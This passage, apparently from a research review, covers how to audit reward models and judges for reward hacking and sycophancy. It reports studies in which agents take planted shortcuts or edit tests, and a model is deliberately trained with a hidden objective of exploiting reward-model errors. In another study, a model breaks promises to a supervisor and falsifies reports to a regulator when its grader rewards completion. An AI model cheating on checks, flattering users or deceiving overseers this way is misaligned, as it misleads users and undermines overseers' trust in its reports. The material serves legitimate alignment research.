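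The effect also depends on how often the policy tries a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. Seven agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) took them in 57% of runs on average, with rates from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for Claude Opus. These rates may be higher than on ordinary tasks because the shortcuts were planted, but they show that a test-only checker would have plenty of rule-breaking to reinforce in some current policies.

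### Can a judge protect honest work?

A developer can add a language-model judge that looks for violations and withholds the reward from any solution it flags. The *BAITBENCH* figures come from two such judges, which had access to the final code, records of the files each agent read and wrote, and recomputed scores. How well judges detect violations seems to depend on the evidence they are given and how subtle the violations are.

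Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a programming environment in which agents could easily cheat by editing the tests or writing the expected outputs into their code. They tried three ways of detecting cheating: extra tests that the agent never saw, a check for edited test files, and a language-model judge. They checked the results against human review and found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the extra tests added little.

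Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, used subtler cases. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to avoid obvious cheating, generated records of coding sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. The final set had 517 records, 249 of them honest. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Judges did better when more of the records in the group were honest. They had more trouble with violations that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code.

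Deshpande and colleagues used macro F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms and averages the results for the two classes, so the scores are not the share of violations that the judge caught. On a set with equal numbers of honest and dishonest records, random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% for records seen one at a time is a very weak result. The 63% is better than chance but still leaves many errors.

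*BenchShield* (2026) reports an even worse result when the judge saw only the task, the agent's visible actions and the final outcome. On a small sample, the judge was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the violations and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper concludes that an agent's visible actions don't contain enough information, but that alone would normally give an accuracy near 50%. The lower figure suggests that the judge relied on misleading signs, or that the sample contained unusually deceptive cases. The paper lists other evidence that can help settle a case, including the checker's own code and a record of whether an attempted shortcut affected the score.

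The effect on training depends on both kinds of error. Let d be the share of rule-breaking passes that the judge flags, and f the share of honest passes that it flags by mistake. If flagged solutions get no reward and rule-breaking attempts always pass the tests, honest work has the higher expected reward only when

$$h(1-f) > 1-d$$

With f = 0.05, the judge needs to catch just over 14% of violations when h = 0.9, but more than 71% when h = 0.3. A judge that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore leave a strong incentive to cheat on hard ones.

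Adding a judge with the error rates in *BenchShield* would shift reward toward rule-breaking. Even if every honest attempt passed the tests, only 37.5% would keep their reward, compared with 65% of the rule-breaking attempts. A matched pair with no reward gap under the tests alone would then have an average gap of 0.275 in favor of breaking the rule.

A direct check is safer for rules that a program can verify. For example, a program can compare the test files before and after a run, and the developer can withhold the reward if they have changed. Rules about the purpose of a task, such as solving the general problem rather than just passing the test cases, still require a judge. An auditor should measure that judge's d and f separately on hard tasks, with the same evidence the judge will have in training. Training will reinforce any violations the judge misses, so d is likely to fall as the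 policy changes.

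## How can an audit find preferences nobody thought to test for?

An auditor who works from a list of traits can't find a preference that isn't on it. The list may also describe the right trait too narrowly. Suppose a user believes NASA staged the moon landing. A test for sycophancy would probably check whether the reward signal favors answers that endorse the belief. The signal might penalize those answers and still favor one that calls the theory false but praises the user for staying vigilant.

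Nobody can test every trait a person could describe, so several research groups have automated the search. They use language models to propose traits and the reward model's scores to decide which to keep.

### An evolutionary search

Wang and colleagues searched the Skywork Llama reward model this way, which is how they came across its preferences for unsourced quotations and for describing how wrongdoers get caught. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests for medical advice and questions about the assistant's political opinions, and had language models write prompts for each. The search runs separately on each topic:

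1. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes traits that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases in a reward model, because it might have repeated biases it already knew about.
3. After near-duplicates are merged, up to 64 candidate traits remain.
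4. A rewriter adds each trait to sampled answers. The resulting matched pairs give the bias strength (the mean reward gap) and the share of pairs in which a language-model judge prefers the answer with the trait.
5. The search keeps the candidates with the best combinations of a high reward gap and a low preference from the judge.
6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and steps 4 to 6 repeat. After five rounds of measurement, at most ten candidates are left.

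The researchers then measured these candidates on new prompts with three rewriters, and removed duplicates and traits that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on prompts the search had never used, for 10 of the 17, the reward model significantly favored the trait and the judge significantly opposed it.

Triple spaces between words were the most surprising of the ten. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a trait. The reward model penalized typos by 0.40 points, but the search can keep a candidate with a negative gap if others do worse. The next variation, doubled words, scored even lower. The one after that, extra spaces between words, raised the reward by 0.91 points and led to triple spaces. A search that dropped every candidate with a negative gap would have discarded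 typos at the start, and with them the variations that led to triple spaces.

Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points in answers to conspiracy believers and lowered it by 3.68 points in workplace emails.

The table shows five of the ten confirmed traits. The gaps and the judge's preferences are averages over the three rewriters. The last column estimates the initial selection pressure from the gap and the trait's frequency p in the sampled answers, assuming the policy's own answers show the same gap.

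| Trait | Reward gap | Judge prefers it | Frequency | Gap × p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces, in political opinions | 1.16 | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| Opening with a claim to be objective "as an AI" | 1.27 | 39% | 0.4% | 0.01 |
| Telling a conspiracy believer that vigilance is responsible skepticism | 0.56 | 22% | 33% | 0.12 |
| Suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory causes distress | 2.82 | 21% | 6% | 0.16 |
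| Encouraging a conspiracy believer to gather evidence | 1.21 | 33% | 17% | 0.17 |

Praise for vigilance has the smallest gap in the table, but it already appeared in a third of the answers, so training could reinforce it from the start. It is also a form of flattery that a test for endorsing false claims would miss. The evidence for the last row is weaker because one rewriter's versions slightly lowered the reward and the judge preferred another rewriter's versions 55% of the time.

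Some confirmed traits are not clearly faults. For example, many people would consider it reasonable to mention a mental health professional to someone in distress. In two of the paper's three examples, the original answer was little more than "I can't help with that", so the reward model may again have preferred added content to a bare refusal. The search finds only disagreements between a reward model and a judge, so it can't find a bad preference that the two share. When they disagree, a person still has to decide which is right.

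### What the search can miss

To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They chose three traits that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They added a fixed amount to the reward of every answer with the trait, subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's, and added random noise to both. Then they checked whether the language model in step 2 proposed the planted trait.

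The language model often listed the planted feature, even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. This is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that the model partly lists whatever features stand out in the answers, whether or not they go with higher scores. The later measurements would have to remove the features that don't.

Success depended much more on how common the trait was. It was highest when a substantial share of the answers had the trait and a substantial share didn't. If almost every answer has a trait, there is little to compare it with, and if almost none do, the language model may never see it. With 100 answers to read, it has only about a 39% chance of seeing a trait that occurs in 0.5% of them. Rare traits matter because a few very high-scoring answers can come to dominate under strong optimization. (Each setting had only ten trials, so the success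 rates are imprecise.)

Variation can find traits that no sampled answer contains, as it did with triple spaces. Of three versions of the search, each testing 320 candidates per topic, the one with five rounds worked best, followed by the one with three rounds and then the one with a single large round. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results, so the ranking is tentative.

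Finding no candidates for a topic doesn't show that the reward model has no unwanted preferences there. One of the 20 topics was a user who strongly believes a subtle misconception, and none of the 17 candidates came from it. Yet Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model preferred the user's wrong suggestion on 31% of their questions. The search requires a positive average gap over a topic, so it would miss a preference for agreement on a third of prompts if corrections scored well enough on the rest.

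### Learning a rubric that reproduces the choices

Another approach is to describe all of a reward model's preferences at once. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method from OpenAI called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). It looks for a written rubric that makes a language-model judge choose as the reward model does. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂, let P_RM be the reward model's probability of preferring y₁ and P_judge the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. ARGO minimizes the average divergence between them:

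$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{RM}} \,\|\, P_{\text{judge}}\right)\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the reward model and the judge both give the agreeing lightning answer a 73% chance, and 0.11 if the rubric instead leaves the judge undecided at 50%.

The search uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write rubrics. The policy proposes several rubrics, the judge applies each one to a set of pairs, and training makes rubrics that match the reward model more closely more likely. The next prompt includes a summary of what worked and what didn't. In one run, early rubrics had elaborate rules for capping scores, which the judge could easily misapply. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better.

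Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first model's rubric put relevance and concrete products, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, and described such products as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favored two mild forms of sycophancy: accepting the user's premise instead of questioning it, and confirming the user's view in a confident tone. The second model's rubric penalized invented details, false claims to have taken an action such as sending an email, and excessive validation of the user.

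This fits the suspicion that ordinary users' ratings favor agreement, but the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who the raters were. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the differences between the rubrics to both the raters and the material they rated.

The rubrics are also incomplete. For the ordinary users, the judge's accuracy on new pairs reached about 76%, which leaves roughly a quarter of the choices unexplained. ARGO scores each rubric as a whole, so a successful rubric could include a line about accepting the user's premise that didn't contribute to its success. A rubric could also omit a preference because the judge already had it. If the judge favored agreeable answers without being told to, a rubric that never mentioned agreement could still reproduce a sycophantic reward model's choices. An auditor could delete one line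 at a time to see whether the match gets worse, and then test the lines that made a difference on matched pairs.

ARGO can also be useful outside conversation. A reward model for web pages turned out to favor content and visual design over function, and in one example it scored the better-looking page higher even though that page's buttons were broken.

### Testing each explanation in both directions

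*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed explanation separately. The method starts with two answers to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scores higher. A language model proposes reasons for the difference, such as "restates the user's situation". A rewriter then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. An explanation passes only if both scores move as expected.

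Requiring the score to fall when the behavior is removed, as well as rise when it is added, protects against a rewriter that raises the score of any text it edits. Suppose the rewriter's polish adds 0.8 points and the proposed behavior has no effect. Adding the behavior raises the score by 0.8, which looks like success, but removing it does too, so the explanation fails. The check can also reject a real preference. If the behavior is worth 0.5 points, removing it changes the score by −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, and the explanation fails although it is correct. RATE's double rewrite would give the right value here.

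He and colleagues also use the results to train the explainer. It first imitates GPT-4o's explanations, then learns from pairs in which one set of explanations passed the check and another didn't. On three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 41% to 48% for a trained explainer with 4 billion parameters.

Even after training, more than half of the explanations failed. If any change in the expected direction counts, and an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower a score, about a quarter of worthless explanations would pass by chance. GPT-4o's rate isn't far above that, so an auditor shouldn't accept a language model's account of a reward model's preferences just because it sounds plausible.

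The researchers identified six candidate faults from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. Four were padding, prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's context, and adding uses nobody asked about. The other two, which concern honesty, were wording more definite than the evidence supports and precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated. In an example of the last fault, the rewritten answer claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" in a forecast, although nothing in the prompt supports that range. A test that only compared hedged answers with direct ones would not detect a preference for made-up precision.

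### Scoring every word, and searching the comparisons

All these methods depend on a language model to think of the right description. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by scoring every possible one-token answer to a question. In the rankings for the greatest thing ever, "Love" or "Freedom" was at the top. One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of about 128,000 tokens, below nearly all the fragments of computer code, a preference nobody had set out to test for.

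A word for gay people ranked very low among the single-token answers. Oddness alone can't explain this, because most of the other tokens are odd answers to the question too. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected answers that reward models learn from. The result doesn't show how the model would score an ordinary paragraph that mentions gay people, and testing that would take matched pairs. Exhaustive scoring also can't go much beyond single tokens, because the same vocabulary has about 16 billion two-token answers.

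An auditor can also search the raters' comparisons before anyone trains a reward model on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into a few features from a large set. They applied it to the differences between paired answers, had a language model describe the features, and checked which ones predicted the raters' choices. They found that users of Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Wang and colleagues tried using sparse autoencoders to find undesirable features inside a reward model, but these early experiments were less productive than their search.

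### Can labeled scores replace the search?

An auditor would have less to search for if a reward model came with a breakdown of its score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, a different group from the one behind the evolutionary search, built ArmoRM to provide one. It has 19 outputs, called heads, each of which predicts a particular kind of rating, such as helpfulness, verbosity or honesty. A small network reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight g_i(x), and the weights add up to one. If r_i is the score from head i, the reward is

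$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\left(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\right)$$

The subtraction is there because most of the heads' scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. Each λ_i is chosen to remove that correlation on a reference dataset.

An informal audit, posted online without peer review, tested whether each of the 19 heads alone gave the higher score to the answer the dataset marked as better. One head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, whose pairs mostly target specific abilities, and 18 passed on pairs built from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings.

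According to the audit's summary, only one head beat chance on HH-RLHF, but the pass mark was 65%. The head labelled "honesty" was right on 56.8% of the pairs, and with 800 pairs anything above about 53.5% is significantly better than chance. A bigger problem is that the audit includes results for heads called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which are not among the heads listed in the ArmoRM paper. Some of the names must be wrong, so the result for "honesty" may belong to another head. The counts of 1, 17 and 18 don't depend on the names.

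A head can score low on HH-RLHF and still measure what it is labeled as measuring. The dataset's raters chose the more helpful or the less harmful answer, and were not asked which was more honest. Suppose the two answers differ in honesty in 10% of pairs, and raters choose the honest one in 70% of those. A perfect honesty detector that guessed at random on the remaining pairs would match the raters only 52% of the time. The audit also used the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample. If most of them came from the harmlessness part, a good helpfulness head could easily score below 50%, because the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one.

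The high results are also ambiguous. When 17 heads with different labels all pick the better answer, they may be detecting general quality. Pairs that differ mainly in one rating are more informative, and the audit used some built from HelpSteer2. The verbosity head was right on 95% of the pairs that differed in verbosity, so that label seems accurate. The helpfulness head was right on 67% of the pairs that differed in helpfulness, while four heads with other labels were right on 71% or 72%. HelpSteer2 has no honesty ratings, so it couldn't be used to test the honesty head in the same way.

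That head learned from GPT-4's ratings of answers under a written honesty rubric. At best, it predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give, so if GPT-4 rated a confidently stated fabrication as honest, the head could learn the same mistake.

Even an accurate honesty head might have little influence on the reward. Suppose that, after adjusting for verbosity, an answer that honestly corrects the user scores 0.3 higher on honesty and 0.1 lower on helpfulness than a flattering answer. If the weights for that prompt are 0.1 for honesty and 0.6 for helpfulness, and the other heads score the two answers equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.03. Different weights on another prompt could reverse the result. Because the weights vary by prompt, *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the internals of reward models, warns against summarizing ArmoRM's preferences as a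 single direction in its internal activity. Before relying on the honesty head, an auditor would have to test it on honest and dishonest answers of equal length and check how much weight it gets on the prompts used in training.

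## Does an audit predict what training does to the model?

An audit often scores answers that the policy would never have written. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps measured on such answers apply to another model. They sorted their prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher mean reward, then ran best-of-N sampling with the same reward model on a different policy, a Llama 3 model that had gone through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning.

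As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had. Some of this is automatic, because best-of-N selects the answer the reward model scores highest. The result is still informative because the reward model's preference, measured on answers written specifically to agree or correct, carried over to another model's ordinary answers. The result holds for each group of prompts as a whole and doesn't show how often the preference predicted the right direction for an individual prompt.

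Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama 3 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. Corrections had the higher mean reward on 60% to 70% of prompts, so counting prompts alone would have suggested the opposite. But both versions were existing public models, so the comparison doesn't test what training on the audited reward models would do. The increase could have come from a different reward, from large reward gaps in favor of sycophancy on a minority of prompts, or from the training method.

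Selecting answers with a reward model and training on that same reward model can have opposite effects. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments with the Claude 2 reward model, best-of-N sampling reduced the mistakes about poems, while training increased them. An auditor who used best-of-N to predict the effect of training would have gotten the direction wrong. Best-of-N, with up to 32 answers per prompt, also made the answers shift less toward the user's stated beliefs.

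For comparison, they also made a more truthful version of the Claude 2 reward model by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement. Selecting with this version gave consistently less sycophantic answers. The ordinary version reduced two kinds of sycophancy compared with no selection, but still chose some sycophantic answers over more truthful ones, so a reward model can reduce sycophancy and still be a poor choice.

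### From rubric to trained model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied every step from an audit to a trained model, using judges with written rubrics instead of a learned reward model. They asked whether rewarding a desirable quality, such as empathy, could increase inappropriate agreement, where the model agrees with a claim it should have challenged.

One study started with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalog of values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The study then selected the 200 strongest candidates, adjusting for how often they came up in conversation. For each one, the same model read 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and an appropriate one, and predicted which answer a judge who strongly prioritized that value would prefer. It predicted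 the sycophantic answer in 18 of the 20 scenarios for empathy and supportiveness, and in 11 for safety.

The researchers chose 20 high-scoring values that were not near-synonyms. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that suppressed it in favor of its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it almost openly. The rubric emphasizing social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The one suppressing social harmony favored factual corrections even if they caused friction.

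Each rubric then served as the reward for a separate GRPO run on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and the model wrote eight answers to each. GPT-OSS-120B, which was not the judge used in screening, scored every answer from 1 to 5. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested the models on about 3,300 new prompts written to elicit sycophancy. The grader for this test had labels showing whether the users' claims were valid, and it didn't see the training rubric. In an earlier check, it had matched the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 examples.

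The models trained on emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on suppressed values. The difference grew throughout training:

| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement, in points | Difference in agreeability, on a scale from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
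| 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.17 |

With about 3,300 test prompts, each model's rate has a margin of error of roughly ±1.6 points, so a three-point difference between two models would be weak evidence on its own. But the difference had the same sign for all 20 values, which would have about a one-in-a-million chance of happening if each sign were a coin flip.

The screening therefore predicted the direction of the effect. It couldn't have predicted the size, because all 20 values had nearly the same screening score. After training, the difference was 5.98 points for supportiveness and averaged about 2.5 points for the 15 values outside the top five.

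The 2.95-point difference also combines two effects. A model trained with a value-neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasizing the values added about 2.0 points and suppressing them removed about 1.0. The reduction is surprisingly small, since many of the suppressing rubrics included a direct instruction to penalize unwarranted agreement. This may be because ordinary chat prompts contain few false claims for a judge to penalize, or because the runs were short. The difference grew by 0.6 to 0.7 points every 250 steps with no sign of leveling off, so a longer run might have produced a larger one.

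The researchers had searched for values likely to cause sycophancy, so they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random. This time, emphasizing some values increased inappropriate agreement and emphasizing others reduced it. Context-awareness increased it, and its rubric rewarded content that fitted the user's evident worldview. Data responsibility reduced it, and its rubric penalized confirming false information to please the user. In these two cases, an auditor could have guessed the direction of the effect by reading the rubric.

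The random values would also have tested the screening better. All the values tested on the 20 scenarios had already been rated as likely to encourage sycophancy, so there was no test of whether the scenarios could identify a value that encourages correction. Comparing the screening scores of random values with the effects of training on them would show whether a low score predicts less sycophancy.

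Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several limits. They used one base model and one training algorithm, and they don't consider 2.95 points an estimate of how much sycophancy ordinary rubrics cause by accident. The screening relied on a single language model, whose judgments they hadn't compared with people's. They also asked that model what an imagined judge would prefer instead of measuring the rewards that the training judge gave. Scoring matched pairs with GPT-OSS-120B and the actual rubrics would have been a more direct audit.

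### Where the prediction can fail

Even an accurate reward gap has no effect on answers that the policy never produces. In an extreme example, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of a set of misconceptions and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A hypothetical perfect reward model, which always prefers a truthful answer to a sycophantic one, still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time.

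The perfect reward would have picked a correction if the sample had contained one, so for about a quarter of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers refuted the claim, at least according to Claude 2, which classified them. If the model had corrected the user once in 1,000 answers, a sample of that size would have had a 98% chance of including a correction. An ordinary policy would correct users more often than this one, which was instructed to flatter them. But where corrections are this rare, an audit could find that they score much higher than flattering answers, and training would still have no corrections to reinforce.

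A short training run can also be misleading because it may miss rare answers. Suppose a policy produces a certain high-scoring falsehood once in a million answers. If each step of the rubric experiment used one batch of 128 answers, a run generated 128,000 answers and had a 12% chance of producing the falsehood at least once. A run of the same length with 960 answers per step would have a 62% chance. When the falsehood does appear, GRPO can reinforce it strongly because it scores well above the rest of its group. A developer could run a small trial, see no problem, and then find one in the full run with the same reward.

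The mix of prompts affects the prediction too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 existing models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, but 14.0% of the time with users who were open to it. If a policy had those rates on every prompt of each kind, the same reward gap would create almost twice as much initial pressure toward agreement with the first group. Training mostly on that group's messages could then have a larger effect than the audit suggested.

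Information about the user can also affect sycophancy. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across the 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average is more than twice the difference that 1,000 steps of training on opposite rubrics produced in the Llama model, although the two experiments used different models. If a product adds profiles to its prompts, an audit that scores answers to questions without them may underestimate how sycophantic the trained model will be in use.

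When a developer combines several rewards, their weights can misrepresent how much each one influences training. Suppose a correctness checker with a weight of 90% scores each answer 0 or 1. A style judge with a weight of 10% scores answers that agree with the user 0.5 higher than answers that correct them, which adds 0.05 to the combined reward. If the model samples eight answers to a math question and half are correct, the checker's weighted scores have a standard deviation of 0.45. GRPO divides differences in the combined reward by its standard deviation, so agreeing with the user adds only about 0.11 to an answer's adjusted score.

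Now suppose the user asks for advice that the checker can't evaluate, so the checker gives all eight answers the same score. If half of the answers agree with the user, the style judge's bonus is the only difference between their rewards. The standard deviation is then 0.025, and the same bonus is worth 2.0 in the adjusted scores, about 18 times as much as before. That bonus determines everything the policy learns from the prompt. An auditor has to test the combined reward separately on each kind of prompt to notice this.

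### Traits that change although the reward is neutral

In all these cases, an auditor with better data could correct the forecast. A change through generalization is harder to predict, because the reward may neither favor nor penalize the trait that changes. A network shares parameters across prompts, so reinforcing one behavior can change another.

Warmth may be an example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

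A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found a more worrying kind of generalization in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this line of work as finding that training on open cheating increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those used in training. A program that checks code never scores ordinary conversation, so it rewards neither honesty nor dishonesty there, and an auditor has no preference to measure. Training with that program can still change how the model behaves in conversation.

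Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. They note that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or permits the cheating, partly reduces the harm. The cheating then no longer conflicts with the instructions. It can earn the same reward with or without the prompt, but the model generalizes differently. An audit of the reward alone would therefore give the same result for two training runs with different outcomes.

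### What the model has learned about its grader

A language model can also learn from text what graders reward, and act on that information even if it is wrong. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, or Python code with unconventionally styled variable names.

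The researchers first trained the model on made-up articles, memos and transcripts that presented these errors as real. This had little effect on its behavior. They then used instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the errors. They removed any instruction-tuning example in which one of the other five could have applied, and they left those five out of the reward in reinforcement learning.

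The model also began exploiting the five errors more often. A matched-pair audit of the reward should have found no gap for any of them, because the researchers had designed the reward to have none. To predict the change, an auditor would have needed to know what the model had read about reward models.

The model also responded to errors it first read about in a prompt. In one test, it received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, even when the blocks serve no purpose. When a user asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. Marks and colleagues found that the model followed preferences attributed to reward models more often than those attributed to other entities, so it wasn't just copying any preference mentioned in the prompt.

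They call this reward-model sycophancy, meaning that a model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users wouldn't want it. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often ordinary training causes it, because the researchers built the model to have this objective and stated the errors explicitly in its training text.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked for a similar tendency in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect just by watching the model, because trying to help the user and trying to get a high score lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

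They solved this by changing the belief. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about a choice that makes little difference, such as how to build a list in Python. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe the preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies have no example to imitate.

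The researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with the user's because describing only the grader's preference gave ambiguous results. If a model read that graders like list comprehensions and then used more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and choose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

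Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, express the result as a grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is how often a copy's answers have feature f. G_f means the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means the developer prefers its opposite. The gap is 1 if the model always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows the developer, and 0 if neither has any influence.

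They checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had independently trained a version to cheat for reward. The grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points in that version and 33 in the original model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had learned cheating less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less.

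The main experiment tested the model at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

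Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

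| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy that broke its promise in 9% of cases had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted it to complete the task, so obedience to the developer can't explain its honesty. The late-stage model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed that rate, while learning that the grader rewards honesty cut it to 9%. We would expect this if the model had already been acting as though graders reward completion. But the researchers suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent, which could have reduced promise-breaking in either copy.

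The effect was also much larger at the late stage than at the early one in a second honesty test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. These results come from intermediate versions of one model, so they don't show how a released model behaves after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference in the documents made one party more persuasive than the other.

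The late-stage result means that the same reward history can lead to very different conduct, depending on what the model later learns about its grader. Further training should correct some false beliefs, because answers based on them will score badly, but it can do so only on prompts that someone grades. Suppose an audit correctly finds that a reward favors honesty in chat, and training on chat makes the model honest there. If the model has also learned that graders of coding tasks reward only finished work, it may still break its promises in a coding session that nobody grades.

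## Can a preference found by an audit be removed from the reward?

If an audit shows that a reward favors agreement with false claims, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward, edit the reward model's internal activity, or change the comparisons or rubric behind the reward. Each approach has worked in some tests. But a fix can also unintentionally change other traits, and repeating the original audit may not reveal the change.

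### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. They start from the policy that training under the drift penalty would normally produce. Among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base policy did, they look for the one closest to it in KL divergence. Training produces that policy if the developer subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

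$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, m₁ is the mean exponential weight of the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the mean for its corrections. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by e^{−βλ}, which makes the two means equal, so agreement stays at its starting rate. The penalty doesn't change the ranking among corrections, so training can still favor a clear correction over a confusing one.

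If every agreeing answer earns 1.0 and every correction earns 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. In the earlier case with rare high scores, the formula gives a penalty of log(3.68/1.65) ≈ 0.80 at β = 1 and about 2.75 at β = 4, even though agreeing answers scored 0.3 points lower on average. A developer who increases the optimization strength therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that keeps the *average* rate of agreement from rising. Suppose a policy starts at 20% agreement on every prompt, and agreeing answers score 1 point higher on half the prompts and 0.2 points higher on the other half. At β = 1, a single penalty of about 0.65 holds the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 26% on the first half and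 falls to 14% on the second.

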